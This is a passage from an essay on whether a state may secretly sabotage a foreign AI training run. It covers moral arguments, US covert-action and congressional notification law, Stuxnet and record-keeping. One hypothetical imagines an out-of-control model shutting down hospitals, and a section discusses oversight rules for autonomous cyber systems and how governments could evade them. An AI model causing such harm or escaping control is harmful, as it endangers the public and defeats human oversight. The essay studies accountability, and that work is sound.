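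Skerker's cutoff may be too rigid for extreme dangers, but it makes sense to demand more evidence when a mistake would harm someone else. A lifeguard with a 40 percent chance of saving a swimmer should still try, but a failed rescue doesn't usually harm a bystander, whereas sabotaging a harmless project does.

Skerker doesn't think legitimacy depends on publicity, but he thinks a government can usually disclose in general terms that it may conduct covert operations, including sabotage, because its adversaries already assume so and take precautions. It needs to hide only the particulars. He also thinks citizens have a duty to oversee their security services. Officials act on citizens' behalf, so citizens share responsibility for what they have asked officials to do, and provocative operations abroad can bring retaliation on everyone.

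The comparison with first aid also suggests a limit to imagined consent. A stranger has to guess what an unconscious person wants because they can't ask. A can't ask its citizens about this week's operation, but it can ask them about M3. Skerker could reply that the citizens' answer might be ignorant or selfish. But the officials' guess about what reasonable people would accept might be too, and the officials have more to gain from guessing wrong.

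### The argument from necessity

A's leaders could concede all this and still say that survival comes first. Threshold deontology is a compromise between deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they would produce better results, and consequentialism, which judges acts by their results alone. In threshold deontology, a moral constraint applies until the results of respecting it would be too bad, and then results decide. On this view, A's government may deceive its citizens to prevent a massacre but not to save some money.

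Gabriel Schoenfeld defends the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He thinks the project's contribution to survival outweighed the loss of accountability, because self-preservation is a democracy's most basic task.

Mokrosinska thinks threshold deontology is incoherent. Borrowing from the legal philosophers Alon Harel and Assaf Sharon, she asks why consequences that are not supposed to determine right and wrong should do so once they are large enough. Her worry that officials will keep lowering the threshold applies to emergency laws too. Mark Tushnet, a legal scholar, imagines a government with a list of the emergencies in which it may suspend the law. When an unlisted emergency arises, officials can claim it is so pressing that they must suspend the list too.

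Governments can extend emergency powers beyond the threat that prompted them, as France did in 2015. After the attacks in Paris that November, the government gained powers to search homes and confine people without a judge's prior approval. Two weeks later the city hosted a UN climate summit, and the authorities used the same powers to cancel marches and put climate activists under house arrest.

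Mokrosinska concludes from this that necessity can't give a government authority. She argues that political authority rests on principles that people can state in advance and that limit what a government may do, and nobody can state in advance what necessity will require. Necessity may still sometimes permit an act that the government had no authority to perform. A secret's being necessary therefore doesn't make it legitimate, though she doesn't conclude that every necessary secret is illegitimate.

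Her claim that thresholds erode is more convincing for some thresholds than for others. Criminal law has long allowed people to kill in self-defense, and the prohibition of murder has survived. But a person who claims self-defense has to persuade a court, which didn't do the killing and usually gives its reasons in public. A's officials would set their own threshold, decide that B had crossed it and hide the decision. Their successors could lower it without anyone outside noticing. Although M3 would not cover every emergency, publishing it would make such a change visible.

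Mokrosinska offers another argument that some secret decisions can have authority. She argues that a government's decisions bind people because someone with legitimate power made them, regardless of their merits. People have to pay a tax even if they think it foolish or have never read the law. If a decision's authority doesn't come from its content, citizens may not need to know the content. The decision must still respect limits such as equality, justice and the rule of law, and the secret must be shallow, meaning that citizens know it exists. The Manhattan Project and the secret CIA prisons in Poland fail the last condition. Mokrosinska's book *State Secrecy and Democracy* (2023) discusses such questions about intelligence programs and secret military operations.

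On Mokrosinska's account, operations under a published M3 could therefore have authority at home, while operations under an unannounced M2 could not. But this kind of authority binds people who are subject to a government, and B's engineers are not subject to A's. If a family votes unanimously to cut down a neighbor's tree, the vote authorizes a member to act for the family but gives the family no right to the tree. Likewise, A's citizens can authorize their government to act for them without giving it standing over B.

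### Vindication and dirty hands

A's leaders could still hope for what David Owen calls vindication, in which a community later judges that it has no reason to regret an act that remains wrong. Vindication falls short of justification, which requires reasons that officials could have given before they acted.

In her Blog of the APA essay, Mokrosinska connects vindication with the problem of dirty hands, which the political theorist Michael Walzer made famous. The ethicist Darrell Cole, writing in Providence (2018), explains Walzer's view that political leaders face ruthless opponents and sometimes have to do evil to prevent something worse. A leader who does so does the right thing but is still guilty. Cole thinks this implies that leaders who order certain covert operations should later admit their guilt publicly and explain why they acted.

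Cole himself rejects the idea of dirty hands. He follows the just war tradition, in which an operation with rightful authority, a just cause, a right intention and proportionate means can be morally good even if it is illegal, and then nobody has anything to repent. Leaders should not order an operation that fails these criteria. He contrasts American support for a military coup in Chile in 1970, which he condemns, with covert aid in the 1980s to Solidarity, a popular Polish movement against the communist government. A's sabotage has no such movement behind it, so A could not claim to be helping B's people do what they already wanted.

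Cole's view is simpler than Walzer's, but it makes it harder to account for what A may owe afterwards. Calling the operation morally good makes it easy to forget that, even if stopping B's run was the best choice available, A deceived its own citizens and damaged the work of people who had attacked nobody.

Vindication and public repentance require that people eventually learn what happened. If A hides the sabotage forever, its officials may privately feel vindicated, but the community has not judged what they did. Mokrosinska leaves open how a community should express its judgment, whether through courts that decline to punish an official, through a public debate afterwards, or in some other way.

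Preventive sabotage also makes vindication too easy. If everyone is still alive a year after A ruins B's run, the sabotage may have saved them, or the model may have been harmless. Grateful citizens might therefore vindicate a pointless operation as readily as one that saved them. To tell the difference, they would need to examine the evidence that A's leaders had when they acted.

### If the project could kill everyone

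If A's leaders sincerely believe that B's model could kill every human being, several of the arguments for letting them act become stronger. Colby's test of self-defense becomes easier to meet. McCabe can safely assume that A's citizens want to survive. On Skerker's approach, people in B would also have reason to accept being stopped, because the model could kill them too.

All three arguments need more than a sincere belief, however. Perry quotes a 1954 report to President Eisenhower which warned that the United States faced an implacable enemy bent on world domination. The report urged Americans to learn to sabotage and subvert more cleverly than their opponents, and conceded that this was a "fundamentally repugnant philosophy". That same year the CIA overthrew the government of Guatemala after the United Fruit Company, an American firm with large plantations there, had asked it to. Officials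 who feared for their country's survival confused its interests with a fruit company's. A's leaders could likewise sincerely fear extinction and still confuse preventing it with preserving A's lead.

Mokrosinska's argument also holds however high the stakes are, because if necessity can't confer authority, greater necessity can't either. A's leaders might be vindicated later, or forgiven because they acted in good faith, but the operation would still lack legitimacy.

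Whether A's sabotage was legitimate or merely excusable has practical consequences. A driver who swerves through a farmer's fence to avoid a child isn't to blame, but still owes the farmer for the damage. If the sabotage was merely excusable, A owes B compensation, and the officials who broke A's own laws may need a pardon. Those officials can't expect their citizens or B to treat the decision as one they were entitled to make.

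An excuse also becomes weaker each time a state uses it. Harel and Sharon describe a necessary violation as a single act that can't serve as a rule for future cases. But sabotage mostly causes delay, and B will probably start another run within months. By then A will have had time to ask its legislature for a rule and other states for a review. If A ruins the second run in the same way, it is following a policy, and a policy needs authorization. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to maintain a standing readiness to sabotage, which a series of emergency exceptions can't justify.

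Extreme danger may still make authorization almost unnecessary in some cases. Suppose B has lost control of a model that is visibly shutting down hospitals around the world, and A can stop it within the hour. A is much like a passer-by who grabs a gunman's arm, because anyone can see the danger and there is no time to ask. With an unfinished model, the danger is disputable and there has usually been time to ask. A's leaders have probably worried about such models for years, and they could have asked voters which projects would be too dangerous to tolerate and what risks of retaliation voters would accept to stop one.

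## Secret oversight committees and later disclosure

A government that can't publicly justify an operation while it is under way can still justify it to a few legislators in secret, or to everyone once the danger has passed. A's officials could offer either instead of telling the public right away what they did to B's training run.

### The president's finding

Suppose A is the United States and the CIA plans to sabotage B's training run. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines covert action as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, in which the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". Sabotaging the training of a leading AI model would almost certainly count. The president must first sign a finding, a written determination that the operation is necessary to support identifiable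 foreign policy objectives and important to national security. No agency may spend money on the operation without one.

The finding has to name the agencies involved and state whether outsiders will help. In an emergency the president can decide first and put the finding in writing within 48 hours. A finding can't approve something that has already happened or authorize a breach of the Constitution or a US statute. But the rules for findings don't mention international law or require the president to set out evidence that the target is dangerous. A finding against B's run could therefore be valid without any discussion of whether the run had crossed a danger threshold like the one in M3.

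Spying doesn't require a presidential finding, because activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence don't count as covert action. The CIA could spy inside B's project for months, and the president would have to sign a finding only when the purpose changed to sabotage, which might be days before the operation.

The president must normally report the finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation starts. In "extraordinary circumstances" the president can limit the report to eight people: the senior member of each party on the two committees and the party leaders in both chambers. The other committee members then get a general description of the finding. Within 180 days the president must either let them read it or give the eight leaders written reasons for continuing the restriction, which can be extended the same way every 180 days. The president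 can also start an operation without prior notice, but must then explain the delay and inform the committees "in a timely fashion," a phrase the law does not define in days.

None of these legislators can veto the operation, because the U.S. Code does not require the committees' approval before an intelligence activity starts. If the eight leaders hear about the plan on Wednesday and B's run ends on Friday, they can demand the legal basis and object in private, but withholding funds would come too late to stop the operation.

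### The same sabotage by the military

Now suppose US Cyber Command, a military organization, ruins the run instead. The legal definition of covert action excludes "traditional military activities", and since 2018 the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* has placed clandestine military cyber operations in that category. Its definition of "clandestine" includes the intent that the operation "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly", nearly the same wording as in the definition of covert action. Two operations with the same target, method and secrecy can therefore fall under different rules depending on who carries them out.

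The military route requires that the operation defend the United States or its allies, so A's lawyers would have to argue that an unfinished model is something to defend against. If they succeeded, the operation would need no finding, and the secretary of defense would report it to the armed services and appropriations committees only afterward. The U.S. Code requires written notice within 48 hours after a "sensitive" operation against a country that the United States is not openly fighting. An operation is sensitive if, for example, it carries a medium or high risk of political retaliation or of unwanted detection. Sabotaging B's run would probably qualify, though the military makes that assessment itself.

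| Route | Who hears about it | When |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, normal notice | Both intelligence committees | Before the start |
| CIA, restricted notice | Eight leaders, with a general description for other committee members | Before the start |
| CIA, no prior notice | Both intelligence committees | "In a timely fashion" |
| Military, sensitive operation | Defense committees | Within 48 hours afterwards |
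| Military, other operation | Defense committees | Next quarterly briefing |

The Hoover Institution's *The Domestic Legal Framework* attributes these military rules to "recurring and constructive congressional engagement". That is fair, since without the rules the committees would depend on the Pentagon's goodwill. But Ali (2019), in *The Bloody Nose*, argues that the 48-hour rule does not change the oversight of some preparatory operations, in which the military gets into foreign systems before a conflict. Ruining a training run probably takes months of such preparation.

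### Committees that must wait

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared the American arrangement with those of five other democracies. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee can require information from the intelligence agencies and hears evidence in closed session. It publishes its findings after the prime minister has reviewed them for secrets. An agreement with the prime minister extends its remit to the National Cyber Force, which conducts offensive operations. But under a 2013 law, the committee can examine a particular operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the matter is not part of an ongoing operation. If Britain sabotaged B's run, the prime minister whose government did it would have a say in when the committee could begin its review.

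The American committees are therefore better placed to object beforehand, and the British one to inform the public afterwards. Australia's committee can't review particular operations, whether past, present or proposed. In Canada a minister can stop the committee from reviewing an ongoing operation, but has to give reasons, and the restriction ends when the operation does. Malik and colleagues conclude that at most one of the six bodies they scored, the American one, could lawfully receive notice of a particular operation in progress. They did the scoring themselves, but three separate runs of a language model reached the same count, which suggests that their reading of the statutes is at least repeatable.

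On one account, legislators got access to secrets in exchange for a promise not to second-guess operations that were still under way. That seems a reasonable trade for an operation that lasts years and ends in public. Sabotage of a training run may be over in days, so a rule that makes the committee wait until the end delays it only briefly. The committee has a harder problem afterwards, because it can't ask about an operation it doesn't know took place.

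### The record since 1974

The duty to tell Congress about covert operations goes back to the Hughes-Ryan amendment of 1974, which followed press reports about the CIA's activities in Chile. It required the president to determine that each operation was important to national security and to report it to Congress in a timely fashion. After that, a president could no longer plausibly claim that the CIA had acted without approval.

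Officials soon found ways around the duty to report. In January 1986 President Reagan signed a finding that authorized secret missile transfers to Iran, and Congress was not told. The Congressional Research Service (2006) describes an agreement that CIA director William Casey reportedly signed several months later, promising the Senate committee prior notice whenever an ongoing operation was to supply significant military equipment for the first time. Casey was hiding such a shipment from the committee at the time. Congress learned of the transfers that November, after a Lebanese magazine reported them. Reagan had also signed a finding that retroactively approved an earlier shipment, which is why Congress banned retroactive findings in 1991.

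The committees have sometimes stopped operations. Just Security's *Will the Intelligence Committees Meet the Challenge of CIA Covert Action* recalls that Edward Boland, who chaired the House committee, backed limits on aid to the Nicaraguan contras and arranged a secret session to brief the whole House. Congress cut off the aid in 1984 and several years later put conditions on weapons for Angolan rebels. A senior US official credited those conditions with helping peace talks. The essay's writer ran the staff of a subcommittee that worked on the Angola bill, so is hardly neutral about it.

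The public had heard about both wars, as it had about Colby's examples, so the committees could draw on allies and public pressure. They would have neither if they alone knew about B's run. And the 1984 ban did not hold, because Reagan's officials secretly continued the aid, partly with profits from the missile sales to Iran.

The same essay lists failures under presidents of both parties, including the committees' weak investigation of the Iran-Contra affair and their inability to obtain information that the George W. Bush administration withheld about brutal interrogations. It quotes the political scientist Loch Johnson, who found that members who see their job as supporting the agencies have outnumbered those who press for accountability. Amy Zegart's *Eyes on Spies* (2011), which Malik and colleagues cite, attributes weak oversight partly to incentives, since few voters reward a legislator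 for becoming an expert on secret programs.

Legislators have also learned very little from some briefings. The Congressional Research Service (2019) reports that observers described certain restricted notifications as oral and often cursory. In 2010 Congress required written notice and added the 180-day rule. But a written finding can still be too vague to tell a committee whose computers the CIA may attack or why. According to *Secret Trump order gives CIA more powers to launch cyberattacks* (2020), a news report reposted by Hot Air, President Trump signed a finding in 2018 that covered covert cyber operations in general, while earlier findings had aimed at a particular goal, such as keeping Iran from a nuclear weapon. The 2018 finding also made it easier for the CIA to approve operations without going to the White House.

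As a partial remedy, the president must also notify the committees of significant new undertakings under an old finding. Significance depends partly on whether exposure could seriously damage diplomatic relations. Ruining B's model would clearly meet that standard, but the president decides whether it does.

### Oversight in 2025 and 2026

Recent events give little reason to think notice has become more dependable. In January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and lawmakers heard about it only afterwards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maduro Capture Shows Limits of Congress's Role* (2026). The New York Sun's *Congressional Democrats Seethe Over Lack of Notice Before Raid To Capture Maduro* (2026) reported that Trump said he had feared a leak. Scripps News' *Democrats slam Trump for not notifying Congress before Maduro raid* adds that the administration called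 the raid a law enforcement action with military assistance. Although the raid was not covert, since the president announced it himself, fear of a leak is an even better excuse for not telling Congress about sabotage. Traditional law enforcement is also another exception to the definition of covert action.

Congress has also had trouble getting ordinary intelligence reports, which are separate from covert action notices. *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) cites two people who said that lawmakers briefly stopped receiving reports from the director of national intelligence after the US strikes on Iran in June 2025 and again after the Maduro raid. A committee that gets less intelligence about foreign AI projects is less able to question a covert action finding about one.

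Even legislators who know about a secret activity may be unable to get their colleagues to discuss it. In May 2026 Senator Ron Wyden tried to amend the classified part of the annual intelligence bill because of activities that worried him. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that the chairman ruled that Wyden's two amendments had missed a deadline, and the majority upheld the ruling nine to eight. Wyden objected that he had filed them five days before the meeting and did not get to discuss the activities even in secret. He and Senator Martin Heinrich voted against the bill, but they can't tell the public what troubled them. The committee as a whole complained that the separation between secret military and secret intelligence programs in space also impedes oversight.

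The number of routes to approval may be growing. The White House's August 2026 memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, lets officials in the Justice and Homeland Security departments approve some cyber operations as part of law enforcement. The program targets criminals, not foreign AI developers. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* notes that the legal authority for private companies that might take part is still unsettled.

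Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and Curlee (2026), in *After Good Faith*, urges the new Congress to demand answers about the administration's treatment of the intelligence agencies. The new committee chairs may well ask harder questions. But a government whose own party runs the committees can expect few hard questions, so a safeguard that depends on which party controls Congress is a weak substitute for public justification.

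### Notice when machines choose the moment

Malik and colleagues propose a stricter duty for autonomous systems, which can start a cyber operation without a person approving it at the time. A government that authorized one for an offensive operation that might affect civilian infrastructure would have to notify a legislative committee within 72 hours. It would have to identify the targets and likely side effects, and confirm that it had established who deployed and commanded the system and had assessed proportionality. The committee could then hold a closed session to question the staff who did the review, and publish a redacted summary.

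The proposal relies on questioning because it is easy to write a misleading memo but hard to keep a false story straight over several rounds of questions. That is plausible, though its proponents know of no direct test among committees that handle secrets. They also underrate existing US law, describing American military cyber operations as subject only to quarterly briefings and overlooking the 48-hour rule for sensitive ones. Their proposal would still add to that law by starting the clock when officials authorized the system rather than when the operation ended.

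Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the main weakness of their proposal is its trigger. The duty to notify begins only after the government has determined internally that a commander is responsible for the system, so a government that never makes that determination never has to notify anybody. They recommend attaching the duty to the authorization itself so that officials can't avoid creating the record.

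This would help, but the government would still decide which authorizations qualify. The proposal exempts defensive systems, so A could call its attack on B's run defensive. A could also have an officer click "approve" before each step and deny that the system was autonomous. Somebody outside the chain of command would need to see all the authorizations, including those that officials had deemed exempt.

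### Answering for it later

Thompson allows temporary secrecy followed by public judgment, a form of the retrospective accountability that he and Gutmann defend. Once officials disclose what they did, citizens can punish them or change the rule. If this works, it influences officials even before disclosure, because those who expect to explain a decision have a reason to make one they can explain.

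That effect depends on when the disclosure comes. In 1975 and 1976, the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry, investigated abuses by the CIA and other agencies. Its archived records became eligible for release only in October 2026 and must still go through a declassification review. Historians will learn from them, but voters cannot remove officials who left government half a century ago. Disclosure a year after the sabotage of B's run would threaten the people who ordered it much more, so it would be harder to get them to agree to such early disclosure.

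Another objection, which the political theorist Rahul Sagar has pressed, is that officials control the evidence the public needs to judge them. They decide what to write down, what to declassify and when. For example, US law on covert action requires the president to record which legislators received a finding and when, and since 2014 has also required a written plan for responding to an unauthorized leak. But the rules on findings set no date for public disclosure.

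Gutmann and Thompson could answer that these are faults in existing practice and that a law could set a date for disclosure. A's legislature could require disclosure after one year, unless a court or panel agreed that a named risk, such as danger to an agent, still justified delay. Officials who wanted more time would then have to make the case for it. But this works only for operations that somebody has recorded, and it does nothing for B before the disclosure.

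### How Stuxnet became public

The public learned about Stuxnet through an accident and leaks. In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a security firm in Belarus, reported unfamiliar and very sophisticated malware, according to Gizmodo's *Obama Ordered Devastating Cyberattacks Against Iran*. An engineer had unknowingly carried it out of Iran's Natanz enrichment plant on a computer, and a programming error let it spread across the internet. Researchers took the code apart but could not tell from it alone who was responsible.

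Two years later, *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) gave a fuller account, based on 18 months of interviews with American, European and Israeli officials who all refused to be named. The officials said that President Bush had begun the program, code-named Olympic Games, and that President Obama had expanded it. Obama kept it going even after the malware escaped. The last attacks in that series temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges Iran was running.

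The governments said much less. Iran first denied that the malware had hit its enrichment plants, then said it had found and contained it. When Sanger's article appeared, the United States had only recently acknowledged developing cyberweapons and had never admitted using one. Obama worried that any admission would help other countries and hackers justify their own attacks. His worry is a practical version of Sidgwick's argument for keeping the exception secret.

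It is unclear how much Congress knew. Malik and colleagues, citing Sanger's book, state that no committee received a briefing before the attacks began. Sanger's article does not discuss Congress. Emptywheel's *DiFi Admits She Okayed Unleashing 21st Century WMD with Inadequate Details* quotes Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate committee, as saying after she had read much of the book, "You learn more from the book than I did as chairman". Her remark suggests that she had learned something officially, but not enough to judge the program. The Council on Foreign Relations' *National Security Leaks and Iranian Revenge* reports that Dan Lungren, who chaired a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, complained at a hearing that nobody had given him the detail that appeared in the press.

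The article came out five months before a presidential election, so voters had a chance to judge Obama for the operation. But much of the debate in Washington was about the leak. Feinstein said such disclosures had to stop. Senator John McCain suggested the administration had leaked the story to make Obama look strong, and Obama called the suggestion offensive (WORLD's *Leakage* describes the exchange). The attorney general ordered a criminal investigation. General James Cartwright, who had helped develop the program, later pleaded guilty to lying to investigators about his contacts with reporters, and Obama pardoned him.

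Whether or not McCain's charge is true, it points to a weakness of disclosure by leak. Anonymous officials choose what to reveal, and people who know less flattering facts may go to prison for disclosing them. A's citizens would be in a similar position if they learned about the sabotage of B's run from people who were proud of it.

### When nothing happens

Nobody has settled whether Stuxnet worked, even though much of the story is public. The Obama administration estimated internally that it delayed Iran's program by 18 months to two years. Skeptics inside and outside the government pointed out that Iran's enrichment had steadily recovered. Both sides at least had physical evidence to argue about, because international inspectors had cameras in the plant and could see which centrifuges the Iranians removed.

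Establishing what the delay prevented is harder still. US intelligence had concluded that Iran suspended major parts of its weapons work after 2003, so Iran may not have been on course to build a bomb. American officials also wanted to dissuade Israel from bombing the plant, so the delay may have prevented a war. Neither the bomb nor the war happened, and nobody can now check whether either would have happened without the delay.

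Sabotaging a training run makes the problem worse because it destroys the best evidence. Suppose that before the operation a careful reviewer would have put the chance that B's model was dangerous at 40 percent. A ruins the run, and a year passes without visible harm. That would have happened whether the lost model was dangerous or harmless, so the reviewer's estimate should stay at 40 percent. If A had left the run alone, a dangerous model might have had an even chance of causing visible harm within a year. In that case, the reviewer could lower the estimate to 25 percent after a year without such harm. Waiting would have given A evidence about the model, but it would also have risked a disaster.

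The threat of later review could make officials quicker to sabotage, even though it is supposed to make them careful. Everybody may see their mistake if they let a dangerous training run finish. But when they wreck a harmless one, they can cite the lack of a disaster that year as proof that the sabotage worked.

The bias reverses if B finds out and retaliates. The public then sees the blackout in A but not any catastrophe that A prevented, and may condemn a reasonable decision. Reviewers make both mistakes when they judge the decision by its outcome. They should instead ask whether the officials' forecast was sound given what the officials knew, and whether the officials had tried anything gentler.

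Two kinds of later evidence can help answer the first question. B will probably train another model, and if A does not sabotage it, its abilities will give some idea of what the first one would have been like. The comparison is imperfect because B may have changed the design or improved its safety measures since.

The other evidence comes from the projects that A did not sabotage. Suppose A's intelligence service gave each of 20 foreign projects an 80 percent chance of being dangerous, and A sabotaged five of them. If the forecasts were good, about 12 of the other 15 should turn out to be dangerous. If only three do, the service was exaggerating badly, and a reviewer might guess that only one of the five sabotaged projects was dangerous. That guess would be unfair if A had picked the five because it had stronger evidence against them. "Dangerous" also has to mean something that tests can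 show, such as the ability to design a weapon, because once the weapon exists it is too late to prevent it.

### What to write down

None of this is possible unless officials keep the right records and make them before they act. For the sabotage of B's run, a later reviewer would need at least:

- the forecast, with a date, a probability and a statement of what would prove it wrong
- the evidence behind it, including whatever pointed the other way and the objections of analysts who disagreed
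- the alternatives that officials considered, such as a private warning or a request for inspections, and why they rejected them
- the rule they applied, the legal opinion, the name of whoever approved the operation, and who heard about it and when
- the harm they expected to bystanders, and later the harm that they found
- whatever A's agents learned about B's model from inside the project, such as early test results

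The last item matters more here than it would for a centrifuge plant. B's engineers know what they planned to build, but A may hold the only record of how the model performed before A's agents interfered. If A destroys that record to protect a source, no one, including B, can show that the run was harmless.

US law already requires part of this list. The finding must name the agencies and state whether outsiders are expected to take part, and the president must record when each legislator received it. But a finding need not contain a forecast that could turn out to be wrong. Without one, a reviewer could establish that the president followed the procedure, but not that the decision was good.

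The agency that carried out the operation should not hold the only copy of its records. As the Iran-Contra affair came to light in November 1986, Oliver North, the White House aide who had run much of it, shredded documents in his office. An inspector or court that had received copies before each operation could still have given them to Congress.
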